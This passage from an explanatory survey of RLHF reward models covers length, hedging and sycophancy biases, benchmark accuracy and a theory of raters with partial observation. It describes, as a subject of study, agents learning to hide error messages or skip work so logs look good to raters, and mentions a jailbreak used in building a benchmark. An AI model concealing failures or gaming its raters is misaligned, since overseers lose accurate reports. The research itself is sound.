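Fein and colleagues also correlated scores with length on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with a wide mix of prompts. Scores rose with length for all five models, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models. The newer models therefore penalized length in matched arithmetic solutions but would appear to reward it in a naive analysis of ordinary answers. Longer answers on RewardBench 2 may be more complete. Arithmetic is also a narrow domain, and the same models may treat padding differently in an essay.

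Fein and colleagues think the newer models' developers overcorrected when they curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare versions of one model trained with and without the curation. Penalizing length can also cause other problems. Lamparth (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a length penalty shortened a policy's answers but made it overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

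### A hedge in front of the answer

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of confidence using four sets of questions with known answers. They introduced the same answer with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

| Reward model | Average loss of accuracy (points) | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one: arithmetic | Same: exam questions in 57 subjects | Same: factual questions with plausible wrong options |
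| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 32.0% | 46.0% | 40.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 24.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 47.1% | 55.6% | 62.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 35.1% | 56.8% | 77.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 26.5% | 46.3% | 66.8% |

In arithmetic, all five models favored the unhedged wrong answer more than half the time, and the leaderboard's top model did so 73.5% of the time. DeBERTa was already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose, so its small loss doesn't show that it tolerates hedges.

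Comparing a hedged correct answer with a wrong one shows how large the penalty for hedging is relative to the credit for being correct, and here the penalty was often larger. Comparing a plain answer with a hedged version of the same answer is less informative. Skywork-Llama-8B nearly always scored the plain version higher, but that would be true whether the gap was 0.01 or 10.

The penalty for hedging also depended too little on whether the answer was right. When both answers were wrong, Skywork-Llama-8B favored the hedged one in only 0.7% of arithmetic problems and 2.4% of exam questions. The AllenAI model was an exception on the factual questions, where it favored the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time. When the answer was correct, it scored the plain version above the hedged one 84.6% of the time on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, but only 23.5% of the time on the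 others. A reward model can thus favor a hedge where its own ranking is unreliable.

In another test, the team appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether each reward model favored higher confidence on questions it got right. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.27 for the AllenAI model, but only 0.07 for the smallest Skywork model and zero for DeBERTa. In the best models, then, the scores weakly connect confidence with correctness.

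### Isn't a hedge a sign that the answer is wrong?

Hedging is often a sign that an answer is wrong. In a test of language models, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. If exactly one of two answers is correct, their errors are independent, and a reward model has only the hedge to go on, these rates justify scoring the unhedged answer about 0.97 higher. Fein and colleagues added hedges regardless of correctness, so the hedges in their experiment carried no information about it, but a reward model cannot distinguish the experiment from ordinary use.

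This defense works best when the model can't judge the answer itself, because a hedge is evidence about correctness that adds nothing once the model has verified the answer. Yet the penalty for hedging was large enough to reverse many comparisons that the models got right when neither answer was hedged, including in arithmetic, where the prompt contains everything needed to check the answer.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which language models were prompted to judge answers to trivia and search questions, with the reference answer provided. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were stated plainly, but only 47.8% when they were hedged. For the larger Llama 3 70B, the rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges based their verdicts on correctness, regardless of hedging. These judges were not reward models, but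 the result shows that a language model can penalize hedging even when it is given the correct answer. It also suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve.

So how should a good scorer treat hedges? Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model capable of the task should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. The reasoning is easiest to see with numbers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains language models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the cost of an error. Answering then pays only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1+λ). That is 50% for λ = 1, which might suit homework help, and 99% for λ = 100, which might suit medical diagnosis. One can extend the scheme to hedged answers, here with λ = 1 and invented values for the hedges:

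| Answer | Ideal scorer | Scorer with a fixed hedge penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, plain | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, hedged | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, hedged | −0.25 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, plain | −1 | −1 |

Under the ideal scorer, a policy does best by answering plainly when it is more than 75% likely to be right, hedging between 25% and 75%, and declining to answer below that. The scorer doesn't need the policy's confidence as an input. Under the fixed penalty, hedging lowers the score by 0.5 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the same answer always scores higher without the hedge, however unsure the policy is. A smaller penalty has the same problem. To make hedging the best choice only when the policy is unsure, a hedge must lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one, which is possible only if the scorer distinguishes correct answers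 from wrong ones at least some of the time.

Length is a simpler case than confidence. In the arithmetic test, an ideal reward model might score the padded correct solution slightly below the short one, but it should score both above the wrong solution.

### Siding with the user

The wording of a prompt can also change which answer a reward model scores highest. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first and added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models then favored that wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

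| Reward model | Favors the user's wrong answer | Favors the user's correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The model got every question right without a suggestion, so suggesting the correct answer should have left accuracy at 100% (right-hand column). DeBERTa's fell to about 60%. Much of its apparent agreement with wrong suggestions may therefore be instability, where any change to the prompt changes how it ranks the answers. That explanation doesn't fit the AllenAI model, which almost always kept the correct answer when the user suggested it and usually dropped it when the user suggested something else.

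The AllenAI model favored the user's wrong suggestion 76% of the time on arithmetic, compared with 27% on the factual questions. A model that only slightly favored the correct answer might reasonably switch, since a user's opinion can be evidence, but this justification is hard to accept for arithmetic.

When the user's question listed the possible answers in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on arithmetic differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct one came first or last. On another set of questions, the order didn't affect its accuracy.

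### Do people share these preferences?

A reward model is supposed to predict raters' preferences, so some of these preferences may be accurate predictions. Checking this requires people and models to judge the same matched pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE to create 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. Three people judged each pair. The study compared their majority verdicts with those of four reward models trained on a widely used collection of preference data, and with those of three commercial language models prompted to act as judges.

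Across all features, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. For reward models, the rate was lowest for lists, at about 15%, and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. People favored the version with flattering agreement about 50% of the time, and reward models favored it about as often. Prompted judges favored it 75% to 85% of the time.

A reward model can often disagree with the majority of human raters even if it has learned their preferences correctly. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. A reward model that learned exactly this would give jargon 0.18 extra points, so the jargon version would win every matched pair, where nothing else differs. If three people each independently pick the jargon version with a probability of 54.4%, the majority favors it in 57% of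 pairs. The model would then disagree with the majority 43% of the time, even though its predicted probability was exactly right. The average disagreement rate of 39.4% is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than it looks.

Disagreement above 50% is harder to explain this way, since the model's choice usually differed from the verdict recorded for people. But the scoring rule counts a majority vote for "tie" as a vote against the altered answer, so some of the disagreement may come from people who didn't mind the jargon. The correlations still point to a real difference. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices, which suggests a slight dislike, and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

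The reward models seem to have learned their preference for lists from the training data. When only one of two answers had a list, raters in that data chose it 65.5% of the time, and the people who judged the matched pairs liked lists too. But those judges liked jargon less than the training data would suggest, probably because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise. In a matched pair the expertise is the same, so the jargon just makes the text harder to read. The reward models had learned an association that held in their training data and applied it where it no longer held. Some of the gap may also be due to the judges and the original raters being different people.

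### Inherited from raters or added in training?

Raters can't be the only source of a reward model's preferences, because models trained on the same judgments still differ. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on different base language models, with identical training data and settings, showed lasting differences in the values they favored. The researchers traced these differences to the base models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank text from their own base model, or its relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models do. The training data contributed to this, but the base model also had its own effect. Fein and colleagues found that reward scores correlated weakly with how typical a text was of a particular language model, at around 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 for single models.

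The three Skywork models share a training procedure but have different base models, so comparing them gives a rough indication of where their preferences about confidence and length come from. All three penalized hedges, by 23 to 31 points, and padding, by 8 to 14 points. Because all three penalized both, the shared training seems to be responsible, while the different base models may explain why the penalties varied in size.

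Some further evidence suggests that the penalty on hedging does not come from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues found that base language models used hedges more often than emphatic phrases when asked to express their certainty, and that versions trained with RLHF did the reverse. A reward model does not necessarily give high scores to what its base model would write, but a base model that hedges freely is an unlikely source of a strong penalty on hedging. The raters' mild preference against hedged text is a more likely source. It is less clear how that preference could have grown into a penalty that outweighs a correct answer, because the raters' choices that Zhou and colleagues counted would justify only a small one.

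## How well do reward models tell correct answers from incorrect ones?

On most benchmarks with known correct answers, reward models pick the correct answer clearly more often than guessing would. One of the best picks it about 75% of the time on demanding science, mathematics and programming questions. Accuracy drops when the wrong answer has the more impressive style. Even high accuracy doesn't show whether a reward model's scores track the facts or the beliefs of well-informed raters.

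### Nine comparisons per question

Early benchmarks often paired a strong language model's answer with a weak one's, so a reward model could score well by recognizing the strong model's style. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that formatting can also distinguish the answers to RewardBench's mathematics questions, because the correct answer often has its final result in a box, while the incorrect one has it after the words "# Answer". Reward models now come close to the maximum score on RewardBench, but part of that score may come from recognizing this formatting.

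In *RM-BENCH*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such giveaways by having the same model, GPT-4o, write both answers. For general questions, they used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules) to make it insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked that the errors were there. For mathematics and programming, GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, and the team kept one correct and one incorrect solution. In the fourth category, safety, the "correct" response is to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

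One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. One reward model gave the correct answer a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

To test this systematically, the team made three versions of every answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting such as headings and lists. Three correct versions and three wrong ones give nine comparisons:

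| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed and formatted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In easy comparisons the correct answer has the richer style, in normal ones the styles match, and in hard ones the wrong answer has the richer style.

The next table shows some results from 2024 and two from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). They trained a reward model on a public preference dataset, then trained it again with more weight on some pairs and less on others to reduce its reliance on style. The first two rows are hypothetical models, for comparison.

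| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always picks the richer style | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Recognizes the correct answer half the time, otherwise picks the richer style | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
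| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted data (2026) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

The Skywork model had the best average in 2024 but did worse than chance on the hard comparisons. Liu, Yao and colleagues conclude that many reward models are closer to "style preference models". But a model that scored answers only on style would get 0% on the hard comparisons, and the Skywork model's results look much more like those of the hypothetical model in the second row. That model picks the correct answer whenever it can recognize it, regardless of style. It gets only 50% on the hard comparisons because it can't recognize the correct answer in half of them.

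Some evidence suggests that style did more than break ties. If it only broke ties, it would help in easy comparisons as much as it hurt in hard ones, and the average accuracy across the two would equal the normal accuracy. The Skywork model's average is 67.8%, about 7 points below its normal accuracy, and the ordinary Gemma model's is nearly 6 points below. So in some comparisons, style probably outweighed a difference in correctness that the model could detect. The rewriting may also have contributed to the gap, since a summary can leave out reasoning that made an answer convincing.

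SOLAR, a chat model whose own word probabilities serve as the score, did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones. It seems to score plainer answers higher, so high accuracy on the hard comparisons doesn't show that a model ignores style. The reweighted Gemma model gained 14.2 points on the hard comparisons and lost 14.0 on the easy ones, while its normal accuracy barely changed. Style affected its scores less, but it was no better at recognizing correct answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found the same trade-off with existing methods. *SteerRM* (2026) raised hard accuracy by 3.4 to 10.3 points in six reward models while preserving normal accuracy.

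Accuracy also varies widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. The Skywork model scored 95.7% on safety but only 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on programming. Excluding safety lowers its average from 70.1% to 61.5%. It scored 28.4% on the hard comparisons in mathematics.

Some of these choices are defensible, because a user might reasonably prefer a full explanation with one mistake to a single correct sentence. For general questions, the short correct answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the formatted wrong ones average 489.

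Newer models trained on more data do much better. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a series of reward models on 26 million preference pairs, and the largest version built on Qwen3 averaged 82.6% on RM-Bench. The average counts the three groups equally, so even with perfect scores on the other two, that model must have got at least 47.8% on the hard comparisons, and it probably scored far higher. In September 2026, it was still ahead of the 20 other systems compared in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). Small differences between papers mean little, because one older model, FsfairX, averaged 67.0% in the 2024 paper and 71.7% in the 2026 one.

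### Human choices and checkable answers

RM-Bench has no human votes, so it can't show whether the reward models that best predict people's choices are also the best at finding correct answers. The Preference Proxy Evaluations, which Frick, Li and colleagues describe in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, test both. They contain 16,038 pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users voted on and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program can check for correctness. The prompts come from tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics, general academic knowledge, programming and following precise instructions.

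| Model | Agrees with human choices | Picks the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 75.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 64.2% | 63.2% |
| FsfairX | 63.1% | 61.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 56.4% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.2% | 64.1% |

The two columns use different questions and have different maximums, so the first row doesn't show that the model is better at identifying correct answers than at predicting people's choices. If 75% of users would choose answer A, even a perfect prediction of their preferences matches a single user's vote only 75% of the time. The model's 70.6% accuracy on human choices may therefore be close to the best possible, while its 75.1% accuracy on checkable answers means it still gets about a quarter of them wrong.

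Comparing two models avoids this problem. RM-Mistral is 2.6 points better than OffsetBias at predicting human choices but 7.7 points worse at picking correct answers. OffsetBias was trained on data designed to counter known biases, which may have made it agree with voters less and pick correct answers more often. The two models also have different base models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that data.

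*RewardBench 2* scored 17 reward models, all trained for the paper, on accuracy and on agreement with human voters, and found a correlation of 0.93 between the two. Three of the 17 were deliberately bad models, trained on data with the preferences flipped, and two of those did badly on both measures, which pushes the correlation up. Without the three, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.63. The other 14 models all agreed with human voters at similar rates, between 59.5% and 63.5%, which by itself makes a high correlation less likely. Among competent reward models, agreement with human voters is thus a useful but quite imperfect guide to accuracy.

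### Planted errors and natural ones

Most of the checkable questions test reasoning, but *RewardBench 2* has a separate test for factual errors in ordinary conversation, built from 475 questions that people had asked chatbots. Nine language models wrote the answers, some of them under a hidden instruction to include subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labeled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and *RewardBench 2* grouped one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four, and *RewardBench 2* discarded the roughly 30% of cases where the two judges disagreed. A reward model passes only if it scores the accurate answer above all three others, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

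Before settling on a mix of planted errors, which models were told to make, and natural errors, which they made on their own, the team tested each kind separately. The test was hardest when all the wrong answers contained natural errors. One wrong answer in the benchmark, about the rules of cricket, mentions a "bat-smacking bonus", which reads like a planted error. Natural errors are more likely to be claims that seem plausible to language models in general, and reward models are built from language models. The policy's errors during RLHF are mostly natural, so benchmarks full of planted errors probably overstate how well reward models catch the policy's errors.

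Labeling errors may explain part of the difference. If GPT-4o and Claude share a misconception, they can mark a true answer as inaccurate, and a reward model that correctly ranks that answer first is then scored as wrong. Such mislabeling is more likely with natural errors than with planted ones.

The labels may also favor reward models that learned from GPT-4o. The team trained reward models on two preference datasets, one of which consists of GPT-4o's judgments. With the same base model, training on that dataset gave factuality scores 8.5 to 12.9 points higher than training on the other. Those models may have learned to recognize errors or to agree with GPT-4o. The size of the dataset may also have helped, since it was more than three times as large as the other.

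The Skywork-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.6% on this test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 75.5%. Gemini presumably knows far more facts than a model with 8 billion parameters, so the test must measure something besides knowledge. The gap may be partly because prompted judges often give several answers the same rating, which earns only partial credit.

### Grading without the question

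A reward model that picks out correct solutions could be checking whether they answer the question or only whether they make sense on their own. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this by changing the reward models' input. The models scored mathematics solutions and had been trained on correctness labels instead of human preferences, so their training directly encouraged them to track correctness.

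Deleting the question changed the scores less than deleting parts of the solution did. In one experiment, a small language model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the team kept the one with the highest score:

| What the reward model saw | Correct, average of four benchmarks | Correct, grade-school problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reward model used | 24.8% | 54.0% |
| Question and solution | 35.2% | 74.7% |
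| Solution only | 32.2% | 68.6% |
| Solution with a different problem's question | 24.0% | 53.8% |

Without the question, the reward model still provided about 70% of the improvement. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly score solutions on coherence and don't verify that they solve the problem.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is overstated. A written solution usually reveals most of the question. One of the paper's examples ends by stating the number of divisors of 196, which is enough to reconstruct the problem. A human teacher could grade many solutions without seeing the question, since a step like "2y = 2, so y = 2" is wrong whatever the question was. The reward models did use the question when they had it. Attaching a different problem's question eliminated the whole improvement, and changing the numbers in the question moved scores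 more than deleting it, especially on grade-school problems. Neither change would have affected the scores of a model that judged only the solution's internal coherence.

Coherence is a better guide to correctness than length or tone, because a solution that contradicts itself must contain an error. But a solution can be coherent and wrong, for example if it starts from a misreading of the question and has no other mistakes. Coherence helps even less with simple facts, because a false claim like "The capital of Australia is Sydney" need not contradict anything else in the answer.

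In an example from Nikulkov, a reward model responds to this kind of fact on the question "What is the capital of Italy?" The example uses a base model with 32 billion parameters and the same word-by-word scoring as the Fibonacci example.

- "Rome" got the highest score.
- For "It is Rome", the score fell during the first two words and rose sharply at "Rome".
- For "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", the score fell as the extra phrase began and partly recovered once the phrase turned out to be true.
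- For "Rome, also known as The City of Love", the extra phrase lowered the score. So did adding "GA" after "Rome", which turns it into a city in the US state of Georgia.

The two nicknames differ mainly in accuracy. Both are fluent and consistent with the rest of the answer, so the reward model must have used some information about Rome to score them differently. That information could be shallow, because "Rome" and "The Eternal City" often appear together in text, and a familiar false phrase might score just as well. This is also a single example, chosen to illustrate the method. Style still had an effect, since the answer scored lower with the true nickname than with "Rome" alone.

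### What a high score can show

A reward model that responds only to style can't score high on a good benchmark. But a high score doesn't show whether the model tracks the facts or what well-informed raters believe, because the two agree on most benchmark questions. For example, the model could prefer "Canberra" as the capital of Australia for either reason.

Developers of the best reward models put a lot of work into informing their annotators. Liu, Zeng and colleagues required human annotators to check facts with a search engine and to have a language model run any code whose correctness was in doubt. These annotators labeled only a small part of the data, but their judgments guided the language models that labeled more of it. A reward model that learned to predict these annotators' conclusions should do very well on RM-Bench and on the checkable questions.

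A reward model's benchmark score doesn't show whether it follows the facts or agrees with informed raters. If raters are right about 95% of a benchmark's pairs, a model that always agreed with them would score 95%, and one that always followed the facts would score 100%. Real reward models score 75% to 85% on the harder tests, and either kind of model could get those scores by making ordinary mistakes. Only the 5% of pairs that raters get wrong could distinguish the two, and benchmark builders tend to remove such pairs. RewardBench 2 dropped questions on which its judges disagreed, and RM-Bench dropped general questions if its human checkers couldn't confirm the error.

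Answer keys and program tests ensure that a benchmark's labels don't depend on anyone's opinion. But a careful rater with the same tools would usually reach the same verdict, so questions labeled this way can't show whether a reward model tracks the facts or informed raters' beliefs about them.

### What a low score can show

Low accuracy is also ambiguous. If a reward model recognizes the correct answer in a share k of the pairs and guesses on the rest, then

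accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2

An accuracy of 75% could therefore come from a model that recognizes the correct answer only half the time, always ranks it first when it does, and guesses otherwise. It could also come from a model that recognizes every correct answer but often gives more weight to other features. Better knowledge would help the first model, while the second would need different training labels or a different way of using them.

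Nemotron-340B gives an answer separate scores for correctness and verbosity, so length shouldn't affect the correctness score. Yet on RM-Bench, Liu, Yao and colleagues found that the correctness scores of right and wrong answers in mathematics and programming largely overlapped. Because the correctness score isn't designed to reward style, the model probably lacked the knowledge or ability to detect many of the errors.

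One can also keep the preference labels fixed and change the base model. Nikulkov did this with ordinary reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset:

| Base model | Predicts held-out preferences (guessing: 50%) | Factuality test in RewardBench 2 (guessing: 25%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 59.8% |
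| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 72.6% |

The model based on Qwen3 8B predicted 90.3% of the held-out preferences but picked the accurate answer on only 40.2% of the factual questions. The 32-billion-parameter version was 3.2 points better at predicting preferences and 32.4 points better on the factual questions. Since the labels were the same, the difference must come from the base model. Greater knowledge is the obvious explanation, but small models may also have learned less from the training. The smallest model did worse than guessing at spotting off-topic answers, which takes hardly any factual knowledge.

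Results in mathematics fit the same explanation. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong at mathematics, got 71.6% on the mathematics questions. One trained on the same preference data but built on Llama 3.1 70B, which is ten times as large, got 69.9%.

If a reward model makes some errors because it fails to recognize the correct answer, those errors should be more common where it is unsure. Wang, He and colleagues tested this with a reward model that gives each answer 32 scores. The more two answers' scores overlap, the more uncertain their ranking is. When they excluded the 30% of problems with the most uncertain choices, the share of correct picks rose from 50.8% to 57.0% in competition mathematics and from 44.7% to 48.3% in graduate-level science. Most of the errors were on the remaining problems, so the model was often wrong even where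 its ranking was comparatively stable.

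## What does a reward model learn when raters cannot see the facts?

Benchmarks rarely include the pairs that raters get wrong, but a mathematical model by Lang and colleagues can predict what happens on them. In it, raters see only part of what an AI did and fill in the rest with their beliefs. A reward model trained on their choices learns how good the AI's work looks to them, no matter how much data is collected. The theory describes AI agents that act on a computer, partly out of the rater's sight, so it fits some written answers better than others.

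### States, observations and beliefs

A *state* is everything that matters about the situation at one moment, such as which programs an agent has installed and which errors have occurred. Each run of the agent is a sequence of states, s. The run's *return*, G(s), is how much the rater would value it if they knew everything about it. But the rater sees only an *observation*, o, such as a log file. The rater uses the observation to form a *belief*, B(s | o), which assigns a probability to every run that might have happened. The theory allows any belief, sensible or not, as long as the probabilities add up to 1.

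The rater values a run at the average return they expect under this belief. If a given run always produces the same log, this value is the *observation return*:

G_obs(s) = sum over all possible runs s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here o is the log that the actual run s produced. The observation return depends on s only through o, so it is the same for any two runs with the same log, however different the runs were.

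Raters choose between two runs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the observation returns as scores. Standard RLHF fits the same formula but wrongly assumes that raters know what happened in each run. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model can learn exactly how often raters prefer one run to another, and the gaps between observation returns can be calculated from those percentages. More data averages out random slips but doesn't correct for a mistaken belief, which shifts the odds in the same direction every time raters compare the same two logs.

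Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this picture of raters is optimistic. Real people don't calculate expected values, and their errors are less regular. The problems the theory describes arise even when raters make perfect use of what they believe.

### Hiding an error message

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and can add a command that suppresses error messages. In a slightly simpler version with invented numbers, a successful installation is worth 5, a visible failure −1, and a concealed failure −2, because the user will run into the problem later without knowing the cause. When the log is clean, the rater thinks success is 80% likely and a concealed failure 20% likely, so they value a clean log at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 3.6.

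| What happened | What the rater sees | True return | Observation return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | Clean log | 5 | 3.6 |
| Failure, error shown | Error message | −1 | −1 |
| Failure, error concealed | Clean log | −2 | 3.6 |

Concealing a failure lowers the true return by 1 point but raises the observation return by 4.6 points, enough for the rater to pick the concealed failure over the visible one 99% of the time.

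A more suspicious rater would help only if they thought a clean log implied less than a 1/7 (about 14%) probability of success. If q is that probability, the log is worth 5q − 2(1 − q) = 7q − 2 to them, which is more than −1 whenever q is above 1/7.

A rater with accurate beliefs may still reward concealment. Suppose half of all installations fail and the agent always conceals the error, so half of the clean logs come from successes, and the rater knows this. The rater then scores a clean log at 1.5, which is correct on average but higher than the −1 for a visible error. If the agent stopped concealing errors, it would get −1 for each failure and still only 1.5 for each success, because the rater would go on discounting clean logs. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the rater reasons perfectly and knows which policy produced each run, though such a rater could judge the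 policy without looking at any logs.

In the paper's version, success always produces a message, and a log without one means the agent either skipped the installation or failed and hid the failure. Skipping is worth 1, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −4 − r, where r is the extra harm from hiding it. If the installation is worth attempting, hiding errors earns a higher rating than showing them as long as the rater, seeing no message, puts the probability of a hidden failure below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% for r = 1. In simulations with artificial raters, the agent's behavior switched exactly at this threshold.

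### Two ways to look better

Lang and colleagues distinguish two errors that a rater can make about a run. The overestimation error is the amount by which the observation return exceeds the true return, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. They then compare the policy that RLHF favors with the one that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the favored policy looks better than the best policy and has a larger average overestimation error.
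- *Overjustification* means that the favored policy has a smaller average underestimation error but a lower true return.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan interviewed Emmons, a co-author of the paper, who illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification with a child whose parents want the house cleaned. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents see it is overjustification. The parents learn something true, but the cleaning takes longer and the child blocks their view of the television.

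Another example in the paper shows how both can arise in the same task. An agent can try to install an optional package, and the installation succeeds half the time. By default, a successful installation leaves no message. The agent can also choose a verbose setting that prints proof of success, which annoys the user, or skip the installation, which also leaves no message. A visible failure is worth 0, skipping 1, a silent success 6, and a verbose success 5. The table gives the average for each policy with a trusting rater, who thinks a silent log has a 90% chance of indicating success, and a suspicious rater, who puts that chance at 10%.

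| Policy | True return | Trusting rater | Suspicious rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install with default setting | 3.0 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Install with verbose setting | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Skip the installation | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The agent learns to skip the work if the rater is trusting, and to add unnecessary output to the log if the rater is suspicious. The default setting is actually the best, but the agent would not learn to choose it at any level of trust, because skipping the work leaves the same log as a successful run that prints nothing, without the risk of an error message.

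Lang and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind always shows at least one of the two failures. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the policy RLHF favors isn't truly optimal, and that the truly optimal policy isn't one that RLHF favors. The reason is simple. On average,

how good a policy looks = its true return + overestimation − underestimation

The favored policy looks better to raters than the best policy, even though its true return is lower. Raters must either overestimate its return more than they do the best policy's, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

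The theorem needs very few assumptions, but it doesn't give the size of the loss, which could be tiny. It doesn't involve intent either, since a policy can learn by trial and error to hide failures without representing what the rater believes. The definitions also don't always match the ordinary meaning of the words. With the trusting rater, for example, skipping the installation counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification, although the agent justifies nothing. The underestimation error falls only because no silent successes remain for the rater to underrate.

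### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

One problem is that standard RLHF assumes raters see everything. Emmons gave Filan the example of a screen that swaps red and blue. If the rater seems to prefer blue, a learner that accounts for the swap can infer that they prefer red.

With uncertain beliefs, the correction becomes a system of equations. In the invented installation example, let x be the unknown value of a success and y that of a concealed failure, with a visible failure fixed at −1. A learner that knows the rater's beliefs can conclude from the comparisons that

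0.8x + 0.2y = 3.6

The true values, x = 5 and y = −2, solve this equation, but so do x = 2 and y = 10, which would mean the rater prefers concealed failures to successes. Even unlimited data from these logs can't rule out the second solution, because the rater always sees the same mixture of the two outcomes.

A second kind of log can resolve the ambiguity if the rater's beliefs about it are different. Say some clean logs also show that the installation took a normal amount of time, and the rater then thinks success is 90% likely. The rater values these logs at 4.3, which gives a second equation:

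0.9x + 0.1y = 4.3

Only x = 5 and y = −2 solve both equations. These values give the learner the true return, even though the rater never found out whether any particular clean log came from a success.

Lang and colleagues characterize exactly when knowing the rater's beliefs lets a learner determine the return. Perfect knowledge of those beliefs is enough in their optional-package task, but the return stays ambiguous in their error-hiding task. They also simulated two versions of each task. Standard RLHF never found the truly best policy, while learning that took beliefs into account found it in three of the four cases. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, since the feedback still left the return ambiguous.

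The learner also has to know the rater's beliefs quite precisely. Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors about these beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But if the rater's beliefs about different logs are similar, even a small error may greatly distort the inferred return. In the example above, a learner that puts the first belief at 75% instead of 80% will infer that a success is worth about 4.8 and a concealed failure 0.1, and wrongly conclude that the rater prefers concealed failures to visible ones.

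### Seeing everything and still missing the error

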